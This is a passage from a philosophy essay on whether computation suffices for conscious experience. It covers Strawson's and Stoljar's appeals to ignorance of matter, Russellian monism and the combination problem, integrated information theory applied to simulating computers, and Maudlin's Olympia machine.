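Rabin (2019), in *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?*, accepts for the sake of argument that someone who knew where every particle was might not know whether there were any koalas. But Rabin argues that this person would still know that some particles were arranged koala-wise, meaning that they would make up a koala if particles ever made up animals. The person could not work out in the same way that particles were arranged as if there were experiences, so a gap remains for experience that has no counterpart for koalas or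 water. Rabin seems to be right, because the doubt about whether atoms compose molecules is not specific to water and does not weaken Levine's explanation of boiling. Aleksiev, in *Lightweight and Heavyweight Anti-Physicalism*, adds that some opponents of physicalism never thought that large physical things were anything over and above the fundamental ones, so Schaffer's argument does not affect them.

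Rabin also worries that such principles could justify too much. If they don't have to make sense to us, somebody could propose that the whole world depends on the state of a single peanut, with a law linking each configuration of the peanut to a configuration of koalas. A computationalist who adopted Schaffer's approach might propose the principle that whatever is in computational state C has an experience of red. Rabin gives this as an example of a law that a dualist such as Chalmers would accept, and calling it a metaphysical principle doesn't make it easier to understand.

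The remaining difference is where explanations stop. Physicists stop at things that seem to have no parts, such as electrons, whereas computationalists would stop at a system with billions of parts. Levine thought it odd to find a brute fact in such a system.

The computationalist has two answers. One is that the toothache is identical with the computation, so there is nothing to derive. Papineau, in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, observes that we would still want to know why firing C-fibers feel as they do, though nobody asks why there is water when there is H2O. Whatever we make of that, someone who gives this answer has stopped arguing from parity, because she is claiming that no explanation is missing rather than that experience is as unexplained as matter.

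The other answer, Fodor's, is that a basic law connects the complex system with the experience. The program is then sufficient for the toothache only by natural law, which is too weak for a physicalist. If computationalists rely only on the claim that matter is just as unexplained, they end up with a view that Chalmers already holds and that the hard problem never seriously threatened.

### Ignorance

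Strawson's appeal to ignorance could do more for computationalists, since it would allow experience to be physical:

1. Nobody knows the whole nature of matter.
2. To know that experience is not physical, we would have to know enough about matter to rule it out.
3. So nobody knows that experience is not physical.

Strawson (1999), in *Realistic Materialist Monism*, argues for this as a materialist who insists that experiences are real. He holds that the felt quality of a toothache is as physical as its location or the mass of the brain. He treats "physical" as a natural-kind term, like "water". People used the word "water" for centuries without knowing that water was H2O, and we may be just as wrong about what it is to be physical. Physics is our best account of the physical, but it need not be complete. Strawson thinks the "great mistake of our time" is to ask how experience could be physical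 given what we already know about matter, because we know nothing about matter that makes this a problem.

Strawson blames the mistake partly on an outdated picture of matter. People first imagine matter as solid all the way through, then learn that it consists of atoms that are mostly empty and have space between them. They may still imagine that atoms contain tiny solid grains, but Joseph Priestley noted more than two hundred years ago that there was no reason to believe in them, and physicists now describe fields and energy. Philosophers who call the brain "soggy grey matter" have the old picture in mind. To Strawson, a play of energy seems less unlike experience than a solid lump does.

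Strawson concedes that picturing matter as fields rather than lumps won't help some philosophers, who find it just as hard to connect experience with fields. They have a point, since a theory of fields still describes only structure and function. But his main claim doesn't depend on this picture. In the London Review of Books, he argues that it would hold even if physicists knew more than structure. Even if they fully understood what charge is, that knowledge wouldn't imply that a charged thing can't have experiences.

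Strawson uses the same point against zombies. The zombie argument begins with the claim that we can conceive of a perfect physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. Such a duplicate would have all the person's physical properties, including undiscovered ones, and the same physical laws would govern it. If experience is a physical property, as materialists believe, then anything without it is not a perfect duplicate. We could know that a zombie was conceivable only if we already knew that experience wasn't physical, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Strawson has no great objection to the step from conceivable to possible, but he denies that anyone can know that zombies are conceivable.

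Stoljar, in *The Epistemic Approach to the Problem of Consciousness*, makes the reply more precise by asking what "all the physical facts" means. If the phrase includes physical facts that we don't know, and some of these are relevant to experience, then we can't really conceive of all the physical facts without experience. If it includes only the facts we know, we may be able to conceive of them without experience, but it follows only that experience depends on something beyond what we know, which would surprise few physicalists. Stoljar's "ignorance hypothesis" is the assumption that we are missing a type of physical fact relevant to experience. It doesn't imply that the missing facts concern the intrinsic nature of matter, or that they are beyond human understanding.

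In his 2006 book *Ignorance and Imagination*, Stoljar illustrates this with a fable about intelligent slugs. They live on a mosaic of tiles shaped like triangles and slices of pie, and some of the slices form circles. The slugs can perceive triangles and circles but not slices. Their philosophers are convinced that circles must depend on something that isn't a circle, but also that triangles could never add up to a circle. They would stop being puzzled if they discovered the slices.

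Critics of this view often reply that what we don't know about matter is irrelevant. David Lewis wrote that physicists understand ordinary matter under mild conditions very well, and that this includes the living brain. Stoljar answers that we understand how the brain's mass depends on the mass of its parts, but not how experience depends on those parts, which is the case that matters. Strawson adds that physicists are still unsure about the nature of particles, including those in the brain.

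The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Stoljar's *Ignorance and Imagination* raises the harder question of whether any fact about non-experiential things could make zombies inconceivable. Mary seems to need an experience of red, and no addition to her library would replace it. Stoljar answers with historical cases. Descartes thought that no purely physical being could use language intelligently, because he knew nothing of computation. Broad thought that the physical facts did not determine the chemical facts, because he did not know the quantum theory of chemical bonds. The reviewer notes that in both cases the missing facts concerned causal roles. The things that Descartes and Broad were trying to explain also concerned causal roles, since using language and forming bonds are things that matter does. These cases therefore give little reason to expect that more facts of the same kind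 would explain a feeling. The reviewer also points out that physicalists who accept an a posteriori identity can admit that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, so they don't need the appeal to ignorance.

Still, the argument from ignorance achieves its modest aim. If we don't know everything that "physical" covers, we can't be certain that a full physical duplicate of a person could lack experience.

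### Misplacement

In 2016 Strawson turned the hard problem around. Strawson (2016), in *Consciousness Isn’t a Mystery. It’s Matter*, claims that we know exactly what consciousness is and that the hard problem is what matter is:

1. We know what experience is, because to have an experience is to know what it is.
2. We don't know what matter is in itself, except where it takes the form of experience.
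3. If something we know seems incompatible with something we don't know, the fault lies in our idea of what we don't know.
4. So the hard problem is a problem about matter, and experience is not the mystery.

In 1714, Leibniz imagined enlarging a machine that could think and feel until we could walk around inside it as in a mill. He argued that we would see only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a conscious state. Strawson agrees, and thinks the same is true of the best brain scans. But Leibniz inferred that physical processes could not be conscious, which assumes that looking at the parts shows us all there is to them. Strawson believes that dualists and people who deny the existence of experience share this assumption. Both are sure that matter can't feel, so dualists add something immaterial, while the others conclude that there is no feeling to explain.

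In his essay for the London Review of Books, Strawson gives the argument in a more general form. We know for certain that experience exists, but we only assume that anything wholly non-experiential exists. If it is hard to see how both could exist in one physical world, we should doubt the assumption first. Strawson thinks it simplest to suppose that matter is experiential throughout, a view close to Russellian monism, but the argument requires only that we can't rule this out.

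The first premise is the most controversial. Kant held that we are aware even of our own minds only as they appear to us. The post on Conscious Entities asks why being a thing should bring knowledge of what it is, since we have to acquire all our other knowledge. Strawson replies that with experience, the appearance is the thing in question. Even if a pain is only an appearance, that appearance is a real event with a felt quality, and calling this event a further appearance would begin a regress. This may show that we know something about the pain by having it, but not that we know everything about it. Strawson himself assumes that experiences also have mass and charge, which we don't notice when we are in pain.

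Computationalists should be wary of using this argument. If having a toothache revealed its whole nature, a toothache could not consist in a computation, because people with toothaches aren't aware of any program. Suppose instead that having a toothache reveals only part of its nature, namely how it feels. Strawson can say that this felt quality belongs to the matter of the brain. A computationalist who thinks the toothache consists in a computation must explain how the computation could have that quality, which is the hard problem again. Illusionists can't use the argument at all, since they deny that introspection shows us what experience is really like.

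Calling the problem one about matter would not make it any smaller, either. We would still want to know why the matter in a brain feels a toothache at one moment and not at another. Strawson admits that we have no positive understanding of how experiential and non-experiential properties are connected.

### What a program leaves out

Our ignorance of matter can excuse a theory of experience only if the theory allows that what we don't know about matter might make a difference to experience. Physicalism allows this. Computationalists hold that it makes no difference, because they think running the same program produces the same toothache in neurons, silicon or anything else that can run it.

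A small addition to Stoljar's fable illustrates the problem. Eight slices of pie around a point make a circle, but eight triangles in the same arrangement make an octagon. The slugs were right that circles depend on tiles, and they were puzzled because they did not know about one kind of tile. But a slug would be wrong to think that circles depend only on how the tiles are arranged. If experience depends on matter the way circles depend on tiles, then physicalism is true and computationalism is false.

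The same difference affects the reply to zombies. In a footnote, Strawson recalls that zombies were once "far more plausible creatures", which only had to behave like people and could have anything inside them. Functionalists were considerably interested in these. His own reply covers only perfect physical duplicates, which a critic of computationalism doesn't need.

| Imagined being without experience | What it shares with a person in pain | Whether ignorance of matter makes it doubtful that we can conceive of it |
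|---|---|---|
| Full physical duplicate | Every physical property, known or unknown | Yes, since experience may be one of those properties |
| Duplicate according to current physics | Every property that physicists can now describe | No, but experience may depend on other physical properties |
| Computational duplicate | The program, in any material the critic chooses | Only if every possible material might have a nature that produces experience when it runs the program |

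Strawson says that we don't yet know everything the word "physical" covers. A computationalist would have trouble saying the same about "computation", because "water" and "physical" refer to things in the world that we can investigate, whereas Block's table for the odd-and-even machine completely specifies what S1 is in that computation. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a physical system to implement a table, but their proposals concern parts, transitions and what would happen under other conditions, which are also facts about structure.

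Stoljar treats functionalism as an objection to the ignorance hypothesis. Many kinds of matter can realize the same functional state, so we might know exactly what functional states are even if we knew little about matter. If all the facts relevant to experience were functional, we would not be missing any relevant facts. Stoljar replies that this depends on what "functional" means. In the widest sense, unknown facts may be functional too. In the narrower sense that functionalists usually intend, mental states are just causal roles, and he thinks the zombie argument refutes the claim that all the relevant facts are functional in this sense. So he uses ignorance to save physicalism from the zombie argument, but uses that same argument against the view that computationalists want to defend.

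His version of the appeal to ignorance does leave computationalists another option, because the missing facts might concern the brain's larger-scale organization rather than the smallest parts of matter. They might include facts about kinds of computation that nobody has thought of, just as Descartes had never thought of programs. This would help computationalists, but they would no longer be relying on any puzzle about matter. They would also have to explain how further facts about structure could yield something other than structure.

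The appeal to ignorance is even harder to combine with the claim that a program makes experience intelligible. Stoljar distinguishes what explains experience from whether physical facts could necessitate it, and he tries to answer only the second question. He accepts that we can't yet fully explain experience because we lack some of the relevant facts. A computationalist who appeals to the same ignorance can't also claim to have fully explained experience.

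### Whether any material would do

The computationalist's best answer is that a program has to run on some material, such as neurons or transistors, and if matter has an intrinsic nature, so does that material. A description of the program omits that nature, which might be why it seems to omit the toothache. But the computationalist adds that every material has some such nature, and that it makes no difference to experience which one. Running the program would then be sufficient for the toothache, even though a description of the program leaves out part of what is going on.

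This can mean that the nature of the material contributes nothing to experience. If so, our ignorance of it can't be why we fail to see how the program produces the toothache. The slugs can see that eight triangles around a point have eightfold symmetry, and learning about the slices would show them no more of that symmetry, because it doesn't depend on the kind of tile.

Or it can mean that experience requires some intrinsic nature organized by the right program, and that any intrinsic nature will do. This position is coherent, and it fits Strawson's suggestion that matter might have experiences only when it is organized as it is in a brain. But then a toothache consists in a material with a certain nature going through a computation, not in the computation alone, and that nature, which the program leaves out, may be what accounts for how the toothache feels.

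Computationalists also need to support the claim that a system with the right organization would be conscious whatever the nature of its matter. If we don't know the nature of neurons or silicon, we have no reason to expect that two systems with the same organization, one made of each, would have the same experiences or different ones. Chalmers's replacement arguments are meant to give us a reason to expect the same experiences. If they are good, they would be just as good if physicists knew everything about matter, so the support comes from these arguments and not from our ignorance about matter.

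A computationalist might point out instead that neurons and chips are both made of electrons, protons and neutrons. Whatever the nature of these particles is, it is presumably the same in a brain and in a computer. The particles may then supply whatever the program lacks, so that everything in our world that runs the right program has a toothache. In that case the program would be sufficient, but only for systems made of our kind of matter. In a world with different particles, the same program might not produce a toothache. A physicalist could accept this, as long as she did not also claim that the program guarantees the toothache whatever it runs on.

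## Whether experience could be the inner nature of matter

If electrons have a nature that physicists don't describe, perhaps that nature makes a toothache hurt. This is the central idea of Russellian monism, which holds that the same properties underlie the behavior of matter and account for experience, so one answer would solve both puzzles. Russellian monists look for the source of experience in properties that a program doesn't specify, but some versions of their view would still allow a computer to be conscious.

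### Two versions of Russellian monism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the view into three theses:

1. Physicists describe only the world's structure and how it changes.
2. There are quiddities, which underlie this structure.
3. Quiddities are relevant to experience, and may make it up, either alone or together with structure.

One can accept the first two theses and reject the third. A dualist might say that quiddities underlie mass and charge but that experience is something else.

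Strawson, Mørch and the philosopher Philip Goff favor a panpsychist version, in which quiddities are themselves experiences. They think a particle's experiences might be unlike any of ours, so they don't attribute human sensations such as toothache to electrons. Amy Kind replies that if a particle's states are too unlike our experiences, we may have no reason to call them experiences. Goff has also suggested that the basic experience belongs to the universe as a whole.

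In the other version, quiddities are what Chalmers calls protophenomenal properties, which make up experiences only in the right arrangement. A rock could then contain the same ingredients as a brain and feel nothing. Chalmers also requires that these properties not be structural, and that someone who knew all about them and their arrangement could work out what the resulting experience was like. Without these conditions, an ordinary physicalist could call mass and charge protophenomenal.

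Russellian monism is attractive partly because it gives experience a place among physical causes. When someone with a toothache reaches for her jaw, events in her nerves and muscles seem enough to explain the movement, so dualists struggle to say what the pain contributes. Russellian monists answer that the pain, or what makes it up, is the inner nature of some of those events. They can also say that people who imagine zombies imagine only the structure of a human being and leave out the quiddities. Chalmers (2013) therefore presents panpsychism as a synthesis of materialism and dualism that accommodates the main argument for each.

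### Mørch's argument

In her Nautilus article, Mørch argues that physical structure must be the structure of something, just as software needs hardware to run on. Structural realists reject this claim. If we accept it, we need a candidate for what has the structure. Mørch proposes experience, which she thinks is the only thing we know of that is more than structure. She imagines someone who has never seen or heard of red and who one day hallucinates a large red patch. This person doesn't know that red resembles orange, that tomatoes are red, or which brain state goes with seeing red, but they still seem to learn what red is like.

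Mørch concludes that experience could be the hardware, which reverses the usual comparison of the mind to software and the brain to hardware. When neuroscientists describe a brain, they describe a pattern of relations, and in her view the things related are the person's experiences. An electron would be a stream of very simple experiences that attracts and repels other streams according to the equations of physics. Since all matter would be conscious, we would no longer have to explain how unconscious matter produces consciousness.

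Critics accuse panpsychists of projecting human qualities onto nature. Mørch asks why the brain, if it is wholly material, should have a different kind of inner nature from all other matter. This gives us some reason to expect that brains and other matter share an ingredient, but not to expect that the ingredient is experience. Brains differ from rocks in how their parts are arranged, and defenders of protophenomenal properties can say that experience appears only when matter is arranged as it is in a brain. Mørch objects that nobody has any idea what such properties are like, so they may only add a second mystery.

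Hiddleston (2017), in *Dispositional and categorical properties, and Russellian Monism*, doubts that there are hidden properties behind the ones physics describes. Anything with a mass of 1 gram accelerates at 1 meter per second squared under a net force of 0.001 newtons. This effect is part of a role, and Hiddleston thinks the property that plays the role is simply the mass of 1 gram, with no need for a second property behind it. He thinks Russellian monists overlook a middle ground between properties that are nothing but their roles and properties whose roles are no part of their nature. For instance, having less mass than a 2-gram object might be essential to having a mass of 1 gram without being all there is to it.

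A Russellian monist can reply that we still know this property only through its role. But there is more to discover only if the property consists of more than its relations, and Hiddleston's account leaves that open. Mørch's argument therefore needs the premises that structure requires a further nature and that physicists have not already told us enough about that nature.

### How small experiences could make a large one

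The main difficulty for panpsychists is called the combination problem, and William James described it in 1890. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence, standing them close together and having each think hard about his word. None of the men would be aware of the whole sentence, nor, it seems, would the group. If particles have experiences, panpsychists need to explain how a vast number of those experiences could combine into one person's experience of a toothache.

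The problem resembles the zombie argument. We can apparently imagine every particle in someone's head being in its usual place and having its own tiny experience, without anyone feeling a toothache. James thought that any group of subjects could exist without a further subject that combined them. Roelofs (2020) therefore asks whether people who accept the usual arguments against physicalism can still defend the view that consciousness in small things makes up our own. A panpsychist who uses the zombie argument against physicalism has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't refute panpsychism.

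One reply, which goes back to Leibniz, is that introspection doesn't reveal everything an experience contains. A taste can seem simple even though it combines sweetness, saltiness and sourness, so the blue someone sees might also have many parts she doesn't notice. According to the encyclopedia, this is only a partial answer. It weakens one reason to think that combination is impossible but doesn't explain how it happens.

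Mørch argues that it is easier to see how conscious matter could come from other conscious matter than from matter without consciousness. She also points out that philosophers have spent much less time on the combination problem than on the hard problem. The second point is fair, but James's twelve men are already conscious, and that does nothing to produce an awareness of the sentence.

Philip Goff's *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism* distinguishes versions of Russellian monism in which quiddities make up our experiences from versions in which they do not. In one version of the second kind, quiddities cause our experiences under special laws. This avoids having to explain how smaller experiences combine into a toothache, but it requires laws much like those of a dualist, and the toothache is again something extra whose place among physical causes has to be explained. Chalmers considers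 the first kind more important for this reason.

### Whether inner natures do any work

Robert Howell objects that quiddities are "just along for the causal ride". As in Lewis's argument, another quiddity, Q2, could have underlain negative charge instead of the actual one, Q1. Electrons would have moved in the same way, so which quiddity underlies charge seems to make no difference to what happens.

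This doesn't follow, because something can be a cause even if something else could have done the same job. For example, we can play the Game of Life with lamps whose sensors count how many neighboring lamps are lit. Coins that we turn over by hand would produce the same patterns, but when we use lamps, the light makes the sensors respond. Some Russellian monists instead deny that Q2 could have underlain negative charge.

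William Robinson accepts for the sake of argument that quiddities are causes, but doubts that experiences are causes merely because quiddities make them up. Russellian monists answer that one could raise the same doubt about any large object, for example by asking whether a rock breaks a window or only its particles do.

If Q1 and Q2 could have each other's roles, people in a world with Q2 would say exactly what we say about toothaches, even if their toothaches felt different or felt like nothing. What we say about our experiences would then be poor evidence for the theory. To avoid this, a Russellian monist has to show that a quiddity couldn't have had a different role, which is hard to do without knowing what any quiddity is.

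### Mary's missing facts

Russellian monists say that Mary's black-and-white textbooks left out the facts about quiddities. Critics reply that if quiddities are protophenomenal, another textbook could apparently describe them. Mary could read it in her room and still not know what red looks like. The gap between protophenomenal properties and experience would then be the same as the one between structure and experience.

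The philosopher Torin Alter answers that the language of science can express all structural facts but perhaps not all facts about quiddities, so Mary might be unable to learn the relevant facts from any textbook. This makes the theory consistent, but it removes our best hope of finding out whether it is true. The known candidates for nonexperiential quiddities, such as Locke's solidity and the power that makes an electron attract protons, don't help much, because Mary could presumably read about them. If the quiddity is instead an experience, it is easier to see why a textbook can't convey it, but then we face the full combination problem again.

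### What follows for machines

Chips and neurons are made of the same kinds of particle, so if quiddities come with the particles, both contain the basic ingredients of experience. Whether either produces a conscious mind then depends on the rule by which the ingredients combine, and Russellian monism doesn't include one. The table compares how three possible rules apply to a person's brain and to two systems that copy it.

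| What determines the combined experience | Separate chips, connected as the neurons were | One ordinary computer that simulates the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The computation | Same experience | Same experience |
| The physical causal structure | Same or very similar experience | Perhaps almost none |
| The particular particles and processes involved | Perhaps a different experience, or none | Perhaps a different experience, or none |

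If the computation determines how the ingredients combine, organizational invariance still holds. A Russellian monist could accept everything Chalmers's replacement arguments are meant to show and add that quiddities explain why the right organization comes with experience.

The last row is possible because two systems can contain the same kinds of particles but use them differently. Nerve signals depend largely on sodium and potassium ions crossing a membrane, while chip signals depend on electrons moving through a solid. If experience depends on which particles carry the signals, a silicon copy might feel different. But nobody has proposed a definite, testable rule of this kind, and the replacement arguments count against the idea.

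The middle row has the most developed theory behind it.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the theory identifies consciousness with a kind of information that requires physical, not merely functional, integration. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, begin with five features that they think every experience obviously has: it exists for the person who has it, and it is structured, specific, unified and definite. They then look for physical systems whose causal powers have corresponding features.

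Unity is the feature that matters most in the case of computers. A person sees the left and right halves of a room in a single experience. Tononi and Koch infer that a conscious system must have causal powers that its parts would lack if we separated them. We can measure this as the smallest change that results from cutting the signals from one part of the system to the rest.

Machine 1, the automaton with three bits described earlier, is small enough to show how this works. Its first bit controls the second, the second controls the third, and the third controls the first. From 110, it always goes to 111. Suppose we divide the bits into two groups and replace any signals from one group to the other with coin tosses. However we divide them, this randomizes exactly one link, so the probability of reaching 111 falls from 1 to 1/2. In a simplified version of the measure, the loss is

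log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit

The full measure also considers how well the present state specifies the state before it. Now suppose something outside the machine, rather than the third bit, sets the first bit. The third bit then sends no signals to the other two, so cutting signals in that direction makes no difference. The loss is log₂(1) = 0, and the three bits do not form a unified whole.

A network whose signals run only forward gets a score of zero for this reason. Yet such a network can imitate one with loops for a limited time. To imitate machine 1 for 100 steps, we could use 101 layers of three bits, with each layer taking its values from the one before. These 303 bits would go through the same sequence as machine 1 without a loop. Tononi and Koch conclude that a large enough network of this kind could behave just like a person for a limited time and experience nothing.

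The requirement that experience be definite offers an answer to James. When two people talk, they affect each other, so together they form a system that is integrated to some degree. But each brain is far more integrated than the pair, and under the theory only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. In one of Tononi and Koch's examples, five small systems score 0.19 each, while the larger system they form scores 0.03, so the theory implies that each small system has a tiny experience and the larger one has none.

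This identifies which groups have an experience, but doesn't explain how small experiences make up a large one. The theory implies that they don't. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) say that the neurons behind a person's experience have no experiences of their own. A panpsychist who adopted this rule would have a new problem. If an electron's experience underlies its charge, that experience can't disappear when the electron becomes part of a conscious brain, because the electron still has its charge.

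Integrated information theory has much in common with Russellian monism but isn't a form of it. Tononi and colleagues define physical existence as the power to affect things and be affected by them, which leaves no room for mass or charge as a further inner nature. When they call experience "intrinsic", they mean that it exists for itself. Since they identify an experience with a structure of causal powers, their theory also faces the objection that structure doesn't explain feeling. Mørch raises this objection when she asks why a system that integrates information should feel pain or delight.

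### A computer that simulates four gates

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to pairs of simple systems in which a basic stored-program computer simulated the other system. Tononi and colleagues describe an example in which a computer with 117 logic gates simulates a system with four. The computer does everything the four gates do, but the four gates form a single integrated whole, while the computer as a whole scores zero. A few of its parts, such as its clock and its memory registers, have small positive scores. The causal structures of these parts are unrelated to the four gates, and would be the same if the computer were simulating something else.

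Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, whatever function they perform. By their theory, a computer might even simulate the neurons of a human brain without sharing the person's experience. Tononi and Koch had earlier compared this with simulating a giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. Like Lerchner's comparison with photosynthesis, the star comparison assumes what is in dispute, but Tononi and Koch don't rely on it alone. They accept that the computer is as real as the brain and that one has to analyze its physical parts. They suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny systems because each transistor connects directly to only a few others.

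The theory allows for consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Chalmers would agree, but he and the integrated information theorists disagree about the ordinary computer. If it keeps the states of P, Q, R and S in four separate places, and changing one of them affects the others as it would in the original, it meets Chalmers's conditions for carrying out the same computation. He would therefore expect it to have whatever experience the four gates have, if any.

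Another example is less of a threat to Chalmers's view. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three systems, each with three binary units, that respond to inputs in the same way and go through equivalent sequences of overall states. Their units are connected differently, so the theory assigns them different causal structures. Chalmers requires the parts to match as well as the overall states, so he can accept that these systems are organized differently.

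### The dispute over the simulation

We can extend Chalmers's replacement argument to this case. Suppose a person's brain already consists of separate chips, and engineers gradually transfer the chips' work to a central computer without changing the person's behavior. If integrated information theory is correct, the person's experience will eventually disappear or shrink to almost nothing, though they will go on describing bright uniforms and a headache.

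Chalmers would find this absurd, but the theory's supporters already accept sudden changes in experience. Tononi and Koch predict that if the nerve fibers connecting the two halves of the brain became steadily less effective, a minimal further change would split one experience into two when the whole brain became less integrated than each half. Their theory thus gives a reason why the change should come at a particular point, which Chalmers's opponents usually lack. It doesn't explain how the person could fail to notice their experience disappearing, except by denying that judgments about experience have to change when the experience does.

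The theory also applies to Bishop's robots, which differed only in routes that their programs never took. Tononi and Koch hold that a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could have fired. If a drug prevents it from firing, it stops contributing, even if it would have stayed silent without the drug. Bishop's robot could therefore lose its experience as engineers delete its unused routes. But when a drug blocks a neuron that would have stayed silent anyway, the rest of the brain behaves as before and the person can't report any difference, so an experiment that relied on reports could not confirm this part of the theory.

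Brain measurements provide some evidence that integration matters for consciousness. When researchers apply magnetic pulses to the cortex of conscious people, the electrical response is complex and spreads widely, but in deep sleep and under anesthesia it stays local or becomes uniform. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it don't report being less conscious. The theory explains this too, because the cerebellum's small modules work largely independently. But computationalists can accept all of this, because the brain's computation also changes in deep sleep, and the cerebellum's differs from the cortex's. These findings don't show whether integration in software would be enough for consciousness.

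The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, makes the opposite objection, that the theory attributes consciousness to systems that do nothing we would associate with a mind. He considers a square grid of n simple logic gates, each of which detects whether its inputs differ. The grid's integrated information is roughly the square root of n, so a million gates would score about 1,000. The same gates in a single line would have a tiny score however many there were. Tononi accepts that the grid is conscious. Since the score grows without limit, a large enough grid would exceed any score, including a human brain's. Many people will reject the theory for this reason. Tononi's supporters can say that intuitions about grids are no more reliable than intuitions about Block's nation, but they then need strong independent evidence for the theory.

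Tononi and Koch argue mainly from the features of experience to the features of physical systems, and this inference has a gap. Even if every experience is unified, whatever produces it may not have to be physically integrated in the way their theory measures. They acknowledge that nobody has proved that their physical requirements are the only ones that fit the features of experience. A computationalist could say that the unity of experience comes from how a program combines information, whatever circuits it runs on.

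Campero and colleagues note that integrated information theorists themselves describe a system's causal structure as a probabilistic automaton, the kind of machine that Putnam used to describe organisms. These theorists reject the idea that a virtual version of the automaton, which exists only in software, is good enough. One could therefore take a position between the two sides, which keeps the claim that the right automaton is sufficient for experience but requires that physical parts, and not just stored values, affect one another in the right pattern. Kanai and Ma say that a stored-program computer may or may not have the causal organization that matters, depending on its hardware and on the virtual system it runs.

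With this stricter requirement, whether a machine is conscious would depend more on its circuits than on its program. That need not rule out conscious machines. According to *AI and Consciousness*, a book by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, integrated information theory implies that engineers could straightforwardly design AI systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness. But installing the right software could not by itself make an existing computer conscious in the way a person is, contrary to what many computationalists have supposed.

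## Whether computation needs matter at all

Integrated information theorists think that experience requires the right circuits, but Bruno Marchal (2004) argues in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* that if computationalism is true, experience needs no circuits or other matter, and computationalists have to explain why matter appears to exist. One step of his argument depends on a conflict that he and Maudlin discovered independently in the late 1980s. Maudlin concluded from it that computationalism is false.

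### A machine that does almost nothing

Maudlin asked how little a machine could do while running a program that supposedly produces a toothache. His argument doesn't rely on the machine being made of strange materials. He couldn't understand how pulses of water in pipes might give rise to a toothache, but he found it just as hard to understand how nerve impulses do.

He starts with Klara, a machine that runs the program in the ordinary way. Any material will do, but he imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. If we know what the troughs will contain at the start of one particular run, we can rearrange them so that Klara visits them in order from left to right. If Klara has to return to a trough, we put a second one further along and join the two with a pipe, so that they fill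 and empty together. A simple arm moving along the row could then make the same changes by filling some troughs with a hose and knocking open the drains of others.

A program for a toothache would be immensely complicated, but three troughs are enough to show how the arm works. Suppose Klara counts the full troughs it has found so far, and leaves each trough full if the count is odd and empty if it is even.

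| Trough | At the start | Klara's count after checking it | How Klara leaves it | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Full | 1 | Full | Nothing |
| Second | Empty | 1 | Full | Fills it |
| Third | Full | 2 | Empty | Opens the drain |

The arm produces the right result, but it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. If the second trough had been full at the start, Klara would have emptied it and left the third full, whereas the arm would have done the reverse. The arm is therefore not running Klara's program, so a computationalist can say that it has no toothache.

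Maudlin then adds a way to handle unexpected water levels. Each trough gets a float, fixed at the expected level, and a copy of Klara, stopped at the corresponding point in the run by a block of wood between its gears. A chain connects the float to the block. The arm releases each float as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still. Otherwise the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over from the arm. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It would respond correctly whatever the troughs contained, so it is running the program. But when the troughs contain what we expected, only the arm operates, and every copy of Klara stays stopped.

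### Three claims that cannot all be true

Olympia creates a conflict between three claims:

1. Experience depends on computation. A system that runs the right program has a toothache, and a system that runs only a trivial program does not.
2. Experience depends on the physical activity present at the time. Two systems that do exactly the same thing physically have the same experiences while they do it.
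3. Computation depends on cases that do not arise. A system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs.

Suppose Olympia runs once with everything connected. It would have responded correctly to other inputs, so it is running the program and has a toothache. Before the next run, we hang a thin piece of metal between the stopped gears of every copy of Klara, without touching them. Any copy that started would now jam, so Olympia would no longer respond correctly to other inputs. It has therefore stopped running the program and should have no toothache. Yet during the second run no copy starts, the metal touches nothing, and the arm moves exactly as before. If experience depends on present activity, the two runs must feel the same.

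Maudlin also imagines that the chains rust a little with each run. Eventually they are too weak to pull out the blocks, and the toothaches have to stop, even though nothing ever pulls on the chains.

Maudlin keeps the claim about present activity because it matches how scientists think about the brain. If two recordings showed every neuron firing in the same pattern, researchers would infer that the person had the same experience both times. A computationalist would first have to check that nobody had cut a neural connection in the meantime, even one that neither pattern used. Maudlin adds that computationalists rely on a similar intuition when they argue that replacing neurons with chips would not affect the mind. This point has less force against Chalmers's later replacement arguments, because his chips preserve what each neuron would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually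 does.

### The ways out and what they cost

One could reply that the activity in Olympia's two runs differs, because different things would have happened in each if the troughs had held something else. Maudlin answers with a pinball machine. If we remove pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same physical reasons, though a harder push would now have a different result. We can define "activity" to include what would have happened, but then the claim about present activity loses its original meaning.

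Someone who claims only that the right program is sufficient for a toothache could avoid the contradiction by saying that the arm alone has the toothache. But the arm does the same thing whatever is in the troughs, so the toothache would no longer depend on any computation that interests computationalists.

A more natural response is to accept that unused parts can affect experience. Chalmers's conditions on implementation already require a system to have the right responses to inputs it never receives, and integrated information theorists say something similar about silent neurons. The drawback is that a toothache can then end because an unused chain has rusted. Evidence from anesthesia doesn't settle whether unused parts affect experience. Campero and colleagues mention the philosopher Colin Klein's point that anesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have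 been active. Such a drug changes both what the brain does and what it could do, so its effect doesn't show which of these matters.

Klein (2008) argues in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* that a system's unused parts are irrelevant to computation. On his account, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. Experience can then depend on both computation and present activity.

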